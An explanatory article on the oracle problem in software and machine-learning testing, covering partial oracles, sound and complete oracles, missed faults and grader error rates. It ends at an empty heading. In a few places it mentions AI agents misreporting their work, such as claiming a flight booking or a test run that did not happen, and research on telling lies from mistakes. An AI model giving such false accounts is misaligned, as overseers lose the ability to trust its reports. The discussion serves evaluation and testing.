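# Test oracles for machine-learning systems: how to know whether an output is correct, and why wrong outputs pass unnoticed

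## What is a test oracle?

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is acceptable. It can be a person, a stored answer, a formula, an older version of the program or a second program. Oracles are often hard to get, because for many programs nobody knows the correct output in advance and working it out by hand takes too much work. This is called the oracle problem, and testers have written about it since the late 1970s. Machine learning has made it more pressing, because a machine-learning program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, and its users want it to handle photographs, translations and long chains of actions for which no table of right answers exists.

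### An input, a run and a verdict

The newsletter Computer Things gives this example of a one-line test: `assert mult(2,3) == 6`. The line runs the program on an input, then compares the output with an expected value, and the test fails if they differ. The expected value, 6, is the oracle, and the person who wrote the test supplied it from their own knowledge.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide every test into an input, a program, an output and an oracle. The oracle is the difficult part. Their running example is a function, isLeapYear, that should return true for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is also divisible by 100 but not by 400. If the function returns false for 1900, it is right, but the tester needs a source for the correct answer. A tester who learned only that every fourth year is a leap year would report a fault in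 a correct program.

Testers noticed early that deciding whether an output is correct is the hardest part of testing. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, 1982) lists what a test needs: a program that runs, a description of its permitted inputs, a way to observe its behavior, a description of its expected behavior, and a method for comparing the observed behavior with the expected. The description of expected behavior was most often missing, so testers relied on hand calculation, simulation or a different solution to the same problem.

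Automation has since widened the gap. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of 694 publications, Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) point out that nearly four decades of research had brought many advances in generating test inputs automatically, but none that helped anyone check the outputs. Each input a tool generates adds another output that somebody has to check.

### Howden's term and Weyuker's objection

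The term "test oracle" first appeared in Howden's 1978 paper *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing*. In 1981, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking test output, such as tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design and requirements (quoted by Michael Bolton on his website, DevelopSense). Adrion and colleagues described a stronger ideal, a source that supplies a complete description of the correct output for any input. Such a source lets a tester check any output, but a tester can sometimes check an output, or at least reject it, without being able to produce the correct one.

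The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker built on that difference in *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982). Weyuker called the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct the "oracle assumption", and considered it mostly false. A 1980 version of the paper calls it "unusual" for an oracle to be attainable in practice or even to exist, as Cem Kaner recounts in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Weyuker called programs without a usable oracle "non-testable". Testers can run these programs on test inputs, but judging the results is impossible or impractical.

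Weyuker described three classes of non-testable program:

- Programs that people write to find an answer they do not have. A program that computes a digit of pi further out than any earlier calculation is one. If anybody already knew the digit, there would be no need for the program.
- Programs that produce too much output to check. Each line may be easy to verify, but there are so many lines that the tester reads a sample and trusts the rest.
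- Programs whose tester misunderstands the specification, meaning the description of what the program should do. The tester then compares the output with the answers to a different problem.

The worst case is a misunderstood specification, because the tester has no reason to suspect that the oracle is wrong. If the programmer and the tester of isLeapYear both believe that every fourth year is a leap year, the program returns true for 1900, which was not a leap year, and the test passes. The tester has used the oracle properly, but it checks for the wrong behavior. Someone who cannot check a digit of pi at least knows that they cannot check it.

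### Rejecting an output without knowing the right one

Weyuker did not conclude that testing such programs is hopeless. Suppose a program computes sines, and the tester wants to check its value for 42° but does not know sin 42°. The tester does remember that sin 30° is 0.5 and that sin 45° is 0.7071. Between 0° and 90° the sine only rises, so sin 42° must be less than 0.7071. The curve also bulges upward over that stretch, so it runs above any straight line that joins two of its points. At 42° the straight line from 30° to 45° has covered 12 of its 15 degrees, and its height there is

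0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) = 0.6657

The correct value therefore lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071, and any output outside those bounds is wrong.

This is a partial oracle, which can recognise some outputs as wrong without knowing the right one. Its usefulness depends on the fault. A common mistake is to pass an angle in degrees to a routine that expects radians. The program would then print −0.9165, and the tester would reject it at once. But a program that computes the sine from only the first two terms of its series prints 0.6674. The true value is 0.6691, so the output is wrong in the third decimal place but still well within the bounds.

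Partial oracles are often much cruder than this but still useful. Kaner gives the example of multiplying 1.465732 by 2.74312. Few people could work out the product in their heads, but anyone can see that 7,000,000 is wrong.

### The oracle as a predicate, and ground truth

Barr and colleagues put these ideas into one definition. Whatever can influence the program in a test is a stimulus, and whatever a tester can observe about its behaviour is a response. A test run is a sequence of the two, with at least one stimulus followed by at least one response. A test oracle D is then a predicate over test runs, that is, a function whose value is true for acceptable behaviour and false for unacceptable behaviour:

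D : test runs → {true, false}

For a program that squares its input, the oracle is true of every run in which the output equals the input squared.

The definition counts running time, the state of a database and power consumption as responses, as well as printed output. Kaner repeats an example from the tester Doug Hoffman, in which a program adds 2 and 2 and gets 4 after ten hours. An oracle that checks only the number would accept that run. Hoffman argued that nobody can specify the complete state of a computer after a test, including its memory, its disk and whatever it may have sent to the printer, so every practical oracle leaves something out. Kaner therefore prefers a modest definition, in which an oracle is a tool that *helps* a tester decide whether the program passed.

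D is a partial function, which means it need not have a value for every run. Weyuker's sine check, for example, returns false for outputs outside the two bounds and has no value for outputs between them. Ordinary testing tools cannot record "no value", so they report a check that does not fail as a pass. Barr and colleagues also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns the probability that a run is acceptable.

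Judging whether an oracle is mistaken requires a standard to compare it with. Barr and colleagues call this standard the ground truth, G, an oracle that has a value for every run and is always right. They add that nobody can know G except in the most trivial cases, so it serves only for reasoning about real oracles. They call a real oracle unsound if it accepts a wrong output and incomplete if it rejects a right one.

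### Where oracles come from

The same survey sorts the literature on oracles into four groups: specified, derived, implicit and human.

A specified oracle comes from a specification, preferably in mathematical notation. For example, the complete specification of a leap-year function is that it returns true exactly when the year is divisible by 400, or by 4 but not by 100. Programmers can also write parts of a specification into the program as assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point while it runs. Barr and colleagues counted 317 publications on specified oracles between 1978 and 2012, more than on any other group of oracles. However, most testers in industry have no formal specification, and those that exist soon fall out of date.

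Derived oracles use other available material, such as documentation, records of earlier runs, a previous version, or a separately written program for the same job (a pseudo-oracle). If last month's isLeapYear returned false for 1900, a tester can require this month's version to do the same. This catches newly introduced faults, but it also requires the new version to repeat any wrong results from the old one. A derived oracle can also compare several runs of the same program. The calendar's leap-year rule repeats every 400 years, so a tester can check that isLeapYear returns the same result for 1900 and 2300 without knowing which result is correct. A program that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes this check because it wrongly returns true for both.

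Some tools derive the rules automatically. Daikon, for example, runs a program many times and lists the conditions that held in every run. Some of these conditions held only by accident, and a person has to remove them. In an experiment by Staats and colleagues that the survey cites, participants misclassified half of the incorrect conditions that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs.

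An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program. A crash is nearly always a fault, and so is a write past the end of a block of memory. Fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until something breaks, works because the same oracle serves for every input. But an implicit oracle can't detect a wrong answer that causes no such failure. If isLeapYear returns false for 1900 without crashing, that is no evidence that false is the right answer. *TinyMonOS* (2026), a paper on an operating system written entirely by AI, reaches the same conclusion from the system's own bugs: an oracle that checks only for errors misses silent defects.

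When none of this is available, a person has to judge whether the output is correct. Research on human oracles is mostly about reducing the effort this takes. One approach is to shrink the test suite so that there is less to judge, and another is to make the inputs easier to understand. Afshan and colleagues, for instance, generated test strings that resembled real language instead of random characters, and found that people judged them faster and more accurately.

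### The machine-learning terms

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines a model as a computer program, often based on machine learning, that processes inputs and generates outputs. Most of the models in the following chapters are neural networks, whose outputs depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training means repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve the model's outputs on example data. A label is the answer that someone has marked as correct for an example, such as "cat" for a photograph. When the examples are questions in an AI test, the labels are also called "reference answers" or the "answer key". A test set is a collection of examples that developers keep out of training and use afterwards to measure the model. A benchmark is a test set with a scoring rule that many developers share so they can compare their models. A language model is a model trained on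 large amounts of text to produce text.

"Agent" is harder to define, and according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the term has no widely accepted definition. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is adequate here: an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight.

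Tests of machine-learning systems have the same parts as the multiplication test, with a label as the expected answer in place of the 6. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, describes an evaluation as an input to an AI system followed by grading logic on its output. The grader, which applies that logic, can be a piece of code, a person or another language model, called a judge model. When the system is an agent, the result can depend on what the grader examines, because an agent may end its work by saying that it has booked a flight when it hasn't. The guide therefore separates the record of what the agent wrote and did from the outcome, which in this case is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

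Language models have added a kind of oracle that falls outside the four groups. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model wrote the oracle for a piece of software or acted as the oracle itself, and they identified the source of authority for the verdicts in each study. Most of the sources they distinguish have a counterpart in the older survey. The exception is the model's own knowledge, which it absorbed in training and which is not written down anywhere a tester could inspect. A developer can instead give a judge model a written specification to apply, but just over half of the studies used no specification. Some of these relied on existing code and others on what the model had learned. If a model's verdict on isLeapYear(1900) rests only on its training, a programmer who disputes it has no written rule to check it against.

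## Why is there no reliable oracle for a machine-learning system?

Murphy, Kaiser and Arias (2007), in *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications*, tested software for a company that wanted to predict which of its devices would fail. Every device fails eventually, so a yes-or-no prediction would have been of little use, and the company needed the devices ranked by how likely they were to fail. The software learned to rank them from records of past failures, using two methods, MartiRank and support vector machines (SVM). The company needed the software because no one knew the correct ranking for an arbitrary set of devices, so the testers had no correct ranking to compare its output with.

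The researchers still found faults. MartiRank crashed when the data included an unusually large number of facts about each device. It also produced obviously wrong rankings, without warning, when a label was negative. For some tests, the researchers built small data sets by hand, following a rule so simple that a correct program had to find the perfect ranking. They knew the right answer only for these tests.

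### The program that learns and the model it produces

Murphy and colleagues tested whether the code did what its designers intended, not how well it learned. The learning program is ordinary code that reads examples and produces a model, and its specification is the algorithm it should implement. Even flawless code can produce a wrong model, for instance because past failures are a poor guide to future ones.

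When a machine-learning program gives an unexpected output, it can be hard to tell whether the code or the algorithm is at fault. In theory, an SVM should learn the same model whatever the order of its training examples. But when testers shuffled the examples, the SVM program SVM-Light produced different models, which ranked the same devices differently. To save time, the program worked on the data in pieces and stopped before reaching the best solution, so the code departed from the algorithm. In another test, one version of the SVM missed the perfect ranking until the testers removed some columns of random numbers from the data. That may not be a coding error, since the method itself can learn badly from noisy data.

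*Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, lists the training data and the framework, a library of ready-made learning code, among the places where a fault can lie. Faults can also lie in the software that runs a finished model, where a coding error that causes a few more mistakes is easy to overlook because the model makes some anyway. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that delivered its Claude models to users in August and September 2025. One of them sometimes prevented the model from considering the most probable next word. Users complained of worse answers, but the company's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. The complaints were also hard to distinguish at first from the usual variation in feedback.

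### No written specification

The textbook *Machine Learning in Production* compares two functions. The first takes a date and returns the date of the next day. Its specification is a few lines long and defines the correct output for every valid date. The second takes a medical image and returns whether it shows cancer. Nobody can write down the rules for that, which is why programmers use machine learning. Instead of rules, they have a general description of the goal and a collection of labelled images. Breck, Cai and colleagues, who drew up 28 tests and monitoring needs from experience with machine-learning systems at Google, also found it difficult to specify a model's behaviour in advance.

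The labelled examples cover very few of the possible inputs. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a small problem by today's standards. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has one of 256 shades of grey. The number of possible images is therefore

256^(28 × 28) = 256^784 ≈ 10^1888

The test set has labels for 10,000 of the roughly 10^1888 possible images. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because nearly all the other images are static that no scanner would produce. But even if only one image in 10^1000 looked like a digit, there would be about 10^888 images of digits to recognise.

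The size of the input space does not explain the problem by itself. A program that turns a picture into its negative accepts the same 10^1888 images, and its tester can calculate the right output for any of them by subtracting each pixel's value from 255. There is no such formula for reading digits, so a person has to look at each image to identify the digit.

Testers often know some of the rules that correct outputs must follow. A program that sorts customer comments into praise and complaints should handle negation, so it should not classify "It isn't a lousy customer service" as a complaint. Such rules are partial oracles, like the bounds on sin 42°.

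### One wrong output need not be a defect

If a program calculated the next day correctly for 99 percent of dates, it would be faulty. Its developers might decide that the remaining dates were not worth the trouble, but they would still call the mistake a bug. Developers of a learned model expect some wrong outputs from the start, and they judge the model by how often it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues define its correctness as

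E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], for x drawn from D

Here h is the model, x is an input, h(x) is the model's output and c(x) is the true label. D is the distribution of future inputs. Correctness is the probability that the model's output for a future input matches the true label. Nobody can calculate this probability, so developers estimate it by the model's accuracy, the share of labelled test examples that it classifies correctly.

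In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) wrote this procedure as an ordinary software test. The test runs the model on every image in the test set and passes if at least 90 percent of the outputs match the labels. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, a model could misread 1,000 digits and still pass. A tester who finds one misread digit therefore can't tell whether it is a symptom of a fault or one of the 1,000 permitted errors.

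The labels do not determine the threshold either. *Machine Learning in Production* describes a screening programme in which about one patient in 2,000 has cancer. A model that reports "no cancer" for everybody would be right 99.95 percent of the time but would never find a tumour. To reject it, the testers have to decide which mistakes matter most, and they cannot work that out from labelled scans alone.

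### Many acceptable outputs, and different ones on each run

A handwritten digit normally has one right label, but a request for advice or a translation has many good answers. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that the acceptable answer can also depend on who is asking, since a product manager and a technical lead may need different answers to the same question. A test has to allow for this variety and still catch real failures.

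Comparing outputs with a stored answer can easily be too strict. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examines a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks for a simulated user. The benchmark's oracle compares the final database state with the state that a set of reference actions would have produced, and it also searches what the agent wrote for certain strings. Only the text search depends on the language of the conversation, so an agent that did the job and reported it correctly in another language could fail.

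The output can also change when nothing else has. A language model usually picks each next word at random from the more probable ones, so the same request can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. An agent that gets a task right nine times out of ten will pass ten independent runs in a row with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. This variation also weakens one of the derived oracles that is easiest to obtain, the output of an earlier version. If the old version's output varied from run to run, a difference between old and new is little evidence of a fault.

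Researchers disagree about how much of the oracle problem non-determinism explains. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) treats it as the central cause, arguing that nobody can specify a machine-learning system's outputs in advance because the system reasons with probabilities. *Machine Learning in Production* rejects this explanation because most trained models always give the same output for the same input, and running a cancer model again on the same scan doesn't help anyone learn whether the patient is ill. The book has the better argument, although language models as people normally use them can give different outputs for the same input. If `isLeapYear` returned true for 1900 on one run in ten, a tester who knew the rule would recognise every wrong run. Randomness means that the tester needs more runs, but it doesn't explain why nobody can judge the output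 of a single run of a machine-learning system.

### Failures in an agent's steps

With agents, a correct final answer may not be enough. Huo and colleagues call the record of an agent's reasoning, tool use, observations and replies its trajectory. When an agent fixes a problem in a software project, the trajectory often has more than 40 steps. They mention a bank that hands loan approvals to an agent. If the agent approves a loan to a suitable customer but skips the identity check, an oracle that checks only the decision would accept it, even though the bank had broken its own rules.

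A tester can check the steps as well, but must then know which sequences of steps are acceptable, and there may be a great many. Huo and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with measuring how much of an agent's behaviour a set of tests covers. Developers can already record trajectories and read them after a failure, but they seldom turn what they look for into automatic tests.

Without a record of an agent's steps, even an obvious failure can be hard to explain. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether it was searching badly, choosing poor sources or using broken tools until they began recording its steps in production.

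*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of reported problems with agents, suggests using the trajectory to check the agent's own account. If an agent writes that it ran the tests, the trajectory should show that it did. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) addresses the harder question of whether a false report was a mistake or a lie, which neither the report nor the state of the task can settle. The paper proposes comparing the report with the judgement the model expressed beforehand in its written reasoning. This method assumes that the written reasoning reflects the judgement behind the report, and it works only to the extent that this is true.

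### When the human checker is no longer reliable

Most of these checks depend on people, at least to write the labels. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) cites the view that the end user is the only possible oracle. That is plausible for handwritten digits, which almost anyone can read. In specialised fields, the work takes expert knowledge and a lot of time, as Zhang and colleagues note. Experts' verdicts also become unreliable near the limit of what they can do.

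Sometimes you can check an output by waiting. The company with the failing devices, for example, could compare its ranking with the failures that followed. But waiting is a bad way to check a large change to a program, because the mistake shows only after it has harmed users.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) gives an example from Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In March 2026 its engineers made a change that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. The change had passed several human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards they gave two models the related code and asked them to review the faulty change. Claude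 Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

This was a single bug in ordinary code, and the engineers already knew about it when they ran the comparison. Still, a model found something that human reviewers had missed. If a reviewer points to a bug, an engineer can usually confirm it by running the program. But if the reviewer reports no bug, the engineer has no comparable test to run, and one who has also found nothing can't tell whether the code is correct or both missed a bug.

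### Labelled data as the oracle

In *Oracle Issues in Machine Learning and Where to Find Them*, Liem and Panichella (2020) consider the argument that developers do have an oracle while they train and evaluate a supervised learning model. Such a model learns from labelled examples, so developers must already know the correct output for every example they use.

Labels provide a reliable oracle for the examples they cover. They exist before the model produces any output, so nobody can adjust them to suit a disappointing result. Comparing an output with a label takes almost no effort, and the same labels can be used to test thousands of models. Much of the measured progress in image recognition depends on labels used this way.

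But the developers want to use the model on new inputs, which have no labels. Liem and Panichella also doubted that the existing labels were all correct. They ran four well-known image models on 50,000 images from the 2012 challenge of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled through crowdsourcing. Each image had one official label out of a thousand possible ones. For 2,269 images, or 4.5 percent, none of the four models had that label among its five best guesses.

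Some of these images were poor tests. In one, all four models predicted "baseball" with high confidence, but the official label was "bucket", for a less conspicuous object in the same picture. Another was labeled "kneepad", although the standard cropping had cut out the kneepad and left a white patch. Among the models' first guesses, the most common confusion was between "laptop" and "notebook", which the labels treat as different things. The 4.5 percent is not the label error rate, since all four models can share a weakness and misclassify a correctly labeled image. To measure label errors, people have to look at the images again.

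A tester can avoid doubtful labels by creating artificial data. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* points out that the right answer for an artificial time series is known in advance, apart from any added randomness. The hand-built rankings of Murphy and colleagues worked the same way. Such data provide a good oracle for artificial inputs, but a model that handles them perfectly may still fail on real ones.

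### Does ordinary software have the same problem?

Much of this also applies to ordinary software. The programs that Weyuker called non-testable contained no machine learning, and Mughal and Bilal observe that everyday software rarely has a written specification. A route planner may find several equally good routes. Concurrent programs can behave differently from one run to the next. When a program calculates a new digit of pi, no human checker knows what that digit should be. Zhang and colleagues write that traditional testing usually assumes that an oracle exists, but Weyuker had already objected that this assumption is unrealistic in many cases.

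So the huge input space, the many acceptable outputs, the variation between runs and the limits of human checkers are differences of degree between machine-learning systems and ordinary programs. An agent's steps also differ in degree, although in an ordinary loan program a programmer has fixed the order of the steps in the code, where a reviewer can read it.

A wrong output means something different for a machine-learning system than for a conventional program. If isLeapYear returns true for 1900, it breaks a rule. Somebody can state that rule, even if nobody had written it down before, and correct the line of code responsible. If a model reads a smudged 7 as a 1, there is no such line to correct. Its developers can retrain it with more examples, but the new model may read this 7 correctly and get another one wrong.

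In supervised learning, labels are used both to train the model and to test it. Liem and Panichella note that the oracle for a conventional program can come from a source with no connection to the program's author. Training and test examples, however, usually come from one labelled collection. If the labellers made the same mistake throughout, it is in both sets. On the affected examples, a model that has learned the mistake will pass and one that gives the right answer will fail.

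## How does a false negative differ from a false positive, and why does it go unnoticed?

Suppose a program stores the first name "Anita" and the last name "Borg", mistyped as "Borgg", and prints them together. Baral and Offutt's *An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests* gives three tests for this program. The first compares the whole printed name with "Anita Borg" and fails, as it should. The second compares only the first name with "Anita", so it passes and misses the misspelling. The third compares the whole printed name with "Anita", so it would fail even if the program spelled the name correctly.

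An output is right or wrong, and a test passes or fails, which gives four combinations:

| | The test passes | The test fails |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct pass | False positive (false alarm) |
| **The output is wrong** | False negative (missed fault) | Correct failure |

A tester can see from the test results whether each output passed or failed, but not whether it is correct. To find that out, someone has to judge the output again with a better oracle.

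A false negative requires a wrong output, and a faulty program doesn't always produce one. Baral and Offutt follow a fault through four steps. The test has to reach the faulty code, the code has to put a wrong value into the program's memory, the wrong value has to get into the output, and the oracle has to check that part of the output. A false negative occurs only when the first three steps happen and the last one doesn't. If `isLeapYear` treats every fourth year as a leap year, a test of 2024 correctly passes because the program returns true, which is the right answer. The suite needs another test, for 1900, to make the program return a wrong one.

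### Sound and complete oracles

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, gave formal definitions of an oracle that is free of one error or the other. Let o(t, p) mean that the oracle passes program p on test t, and let corr(t, p, s) mean that p does on test t what its specification s requires. Here s stands for what the program really ought to do, which may differ from what any document says. With the arrow read as "implies", an oracle is

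sound if o(t, p) ⇒ corr(t, p, s)

complete if corr(t, p, s) ⇒ o(t, p)

An oracle is sound if every output it passes is right, which rules out false negatives, and complete if it passes every right output, which rules out false positives. Either property is easy to get alone, since an oracle that fails everything is sound and one that passes everything is complete. Gourlay's older theory of testing required only that a correct program pass every test. Staats and colleagues objected that an oracle that always returns "pass" would meet this requirement.

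Passing tests show that a program is correct on those tests only if the oracle is sound, a condition testers often leave out. Staats and colleagues consider sound oracles rare, since an oracle may leave part of the output unchecked. They think most oracles are meant to be complete, though these have flaws too. In their example, the expected output is 1⅓ and the program prints 1.3334, which is accurate enough for its users but fails an exact comparison.

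The tester could allow a difference of 0.01 to remove this false alarm. But a program that prints 1.34 would then pass too, and if its users need three correct decimals, the test would miss a fault. Barr and colleagues write that an oracle cannot, in general, be both sound and complete.

### Two opposite uses of the same names

In the table above, a result is "positive" when the test reports a fault, just as a medical test is positive when it reports a disease. Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2019) use the word this way in *An Empirical Validation of Oracle Improvement*, so for them a sound oracle has no false negatives. Baral and Offutt instead call a pass positive, so in their terms a test that misses a fault gives a false positive.

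Much of the work on AI graders follows Baral and Offutt's convention. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty rewards in the training of language models, counts a wrong answer that earns a reward as a false positive. A reported false-positive rate of 5 percent may mean that a grader passes one wrong answer in 20 or, under the other convention, that it fails one right answer in 20. "Missed fault" and "false alarm" mean the same under both conventions.

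### Why look at a passing test?

Programmers usually investigate a failed test, and may find that the program was right and the test was wrong (a false positive). They have no reason to investigate a passing test, so a fault it missed (a false negative) can go unnoticed. In 1982, Weyuker judged false negatives to be the more common error.

Data on repaired tests seem to contradict this. *An Empirical Study of Bugs in Test Code*, by Vahabzadeh, Milani Fard and Mesbah, collected 5,556 reports of test bugs that programmers had fixed in the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects, and classified a random sample of 443. In 428 of these (97 percent), the test could fail even though the program was correct. Only 15 were "silent horrors", the researchers' term for tests that pass while the program is or could be wrong.

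But people report only the bugs they notice. The 3 percent is the share of silent horrors among the test bugs that people found, so it is weak evidence of how many there are. Baral and Offutt raise this objection to the study, asking "why look at a passing test?"

Their own experiments avoided the problem by checking every test, including those that passed. They asked people to write tests for small programs with five known faults, and ran each test on separate versions of the program, one for each fault. Then they replaced the tester's oracle with one that compared the entire printed output. If a test passed with the tester's oracle but failed with the replacement, the tester's oracle had missed a wrong output.

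Student teams wrote 137 tests for a program that schedules repeat quizzes. Run on the five faulty versions, these tests triggered a wrong output 27 times and missed it in 19 of those cases. Professionals at a software company tested the same program and missed 13 of 14 wrong outputs. On a simpler program that prints a calendar, students missed 47 of 163. The paper reports that between 39 and 95 percent of the tests that trigger a wrong output fail to detect it, but the lower figure is the calendar program's average over the five faults. Pooling all the calendar runs gives 29 percent.

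These numbers are small, especially for the professionals, who wrote only 14 tests in all. Some of the students also made little effort. The experiments can't establish a general rate, but they make it hard to believe that missed faults are as rare as the bug reports suggest.

Programming agents often test their own code before handing it over, and they can be falsely reassured in the same way. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59 percent of the agents' failed submissions had passed the agent's own tests, with a range of 47 to 77 percent across ten models. That figure may include cases where the tests never reached the faulty code, as well as cases where they ran it and missed the fault. In both cases every test passed, so the agent had no failure to investigate.

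### Ten thousand tests

Suppose a tester runs a system on 10,000 inputs and 500 of the outputs are wrong. The oracle catches 60 percent of the wrong outputs and mistakenly fails 2 percent of the right ones. The results are then:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | 9,310 | 190 | 9,500 |
| **Wrong output** | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| **Total** | 9,510 | 490 | 10,000 |

The oracle reports 490 failures, of which 300 are real and 190 are false alarms. It misses another 200 wrong outputs, which is two in five of all the wrong outputs. The oracle still looks excellent because its pass rate is 95.1 percent and the system's true accuracy is 95.0 percent. These figures are close only because the 200 missed faults and the 190 false alarms nearly cancel.

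Suppose a careful tester reviews all 490 failures, recognises the 190 false alarms and counts them as passes. The apparent accuracy rises to 9,700 out of 10,000, or 97.0 percent. Every correction was right, but the estimate is now two percentage points too high, up from a tenth of a point before the review.

The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that the oracle fails, and b the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Then

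pass rate before the review = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

pass rate after the review = p + (1 − p)b

The review removes the false alarms, which lowered the pass rate, but leaves the missed faults, which raise it. The pass rate is then too high unless b is zero or every output is right.

In discrepancy analysis, medical researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one and re-examine only the patients on whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate a test without a perfect standard, says this method is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. A developer who rechecks a benchmark's answer key only where the model disagreed with it makes a similar mistake, because they never recheck the wrong answers that the model and the key share.

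Testers can review some of the passes too, but this is tedious. In the example, about three in five failures are real, whereas only one pass in 48 is a wrong output that the test missed. The tester can review a random sample of 500 instead of all 9,510 passes. The sample would contain about ten wrong outputs, which is enough to show that 97.0 percent is too high, but most of the missed faults would remain undetected.

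### The same grader on harder tasks

How far anyone can trust a pass also depends on how often the system is right. Take a grader that passes every right output and 5 percent of the wrong ones. The share of passes that are right is

p / (p + 0.05(1 − p))

If the system is right 20 percent of the time, the share of passes that are right is 0.20/0.24, or 83 percent. If the tasks are so hard that the system is right only 1 percent of the time, that share falls to 0.01/0.0595, or 17 percent. The grader is equally strict in both cases, but the hard tasks produce few right outputs and many wrong ones that might pass. The measured pass rate on the hard tasks is 5.95 percent, nearly six times the percentage of outputs that are right.

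This is awkward for AI developers, who like to test new models on tasks that earlier models could not do. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends investigating any odd pattern of results in a trial run. For example, if agents succeed only on the difficult tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

The calculation also assumes that the 5 percent stays fixed, which favors the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of a grader that had no reference answers. It rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably more convincing. Its false alarms also varied with the difficulty of the problems. It rejected 49 percent of the right answers to the hardest quarter and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. An error rate measured on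 one model and one set of tasks may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### How a wrong output passes

The simplest way for a test to miss a fault is to have no assertions. One tester in Baral and Offutt's experiments wrote tests like this, which could fail only if the program crashed. Of the 15 silent bugs that Vahabzadeh and colleagues found, six were missing assertions and another four were assertions that checked the wrong condition or variable. Repairing the tests revealed that two of the 15 had been hiding faults in the program itself. In the database project Accumulo, for instance, the tests started jobs without checking whether they succeeded, and the jobs had been failing.

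An assertion can also check the right variable too loosely. Jahangirova and colleagues give the example of `getMax`, which returns the larger of two numbers. Its assertion requires the result to be at least as large as each input. If a fault makes the function return −a instead of its first input, a, then for the inputs −1 and −110 it returns 1 instead of −1. The assertion still holds because 1 is larger than both inputs. To catch the fault, the programmer has to add a requirement that the result equal one of the inputs.

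In other cases the wrong value is somewhere the oracle doesn't check, such as a database, and checking everything is often impractical. Baral and Offutt mention testing a sorting program on an array of thousands of numbers. A tester might check only that the result is in order, but then the wrong outputs 3, 3, 3 and 0, 0, 0 would both pass for the input 5, 3, 4.

Sometimes a test passes because it contains a good assertion that never runs. Programmers call such a test a "rotten green test", after the colour that testing tools use for a pass. One of the silent bugs in the Apache sample was in a test that searched for data its session had no access to, so the search always came back empty and there was nothing to check. A loop that inspects every result also passes when there are no results. Tests that a tool skips, perhaps because a library is missing, can also go unnoticed if the summary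 shows only the number of failures.

### Expected values copied from the system

A tester may also run the program and store its output as the expected value. One of the faults in the calendar program gave August only 30 days, and some of Baral and Offutt's testers wrote an expected calendar for August that ended on the 30th. They had assumed the program was right, so their tests passed and did not reveal the fault.

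Language models that write tests can make the same mistake on a large scale. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, using 145 past changes to the open-source projects SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They put faults into the changed code and kept only those that the project's own tests missed but some other test could catch. A language model then received the original code and the faulty new code, but not the correct new code, and wrote tests for the new code. It could revise each test up to six times to make it pass.

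The researchers ran every test on the faulty and the correct code. Depending on the project, between 8 and 17 percent of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4 to 4.8 percent did the reverse and revealed the fault. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both.

The test-writing tools that the researchers modelled would normally have lost even the few useful tests, because they keep a test only if it passes on the code they are given. If that code is faulty, a test with the right expected value fails, and the tool repairs or discards it. The researchers kept the failing tests on purpose for this experiment.

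A test that expects a program's faulty behavior passes until somebody corrects the program. It then fails, so the test that missed the fault now raises a false alarm. The programmer has to work out whether the correction or the test is wrong, and one who trusts the test may put the fault back. After several later changes to the projects, 83 to 91 percent of these tests still passed only on the faulty code.

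### Graders that pass by default

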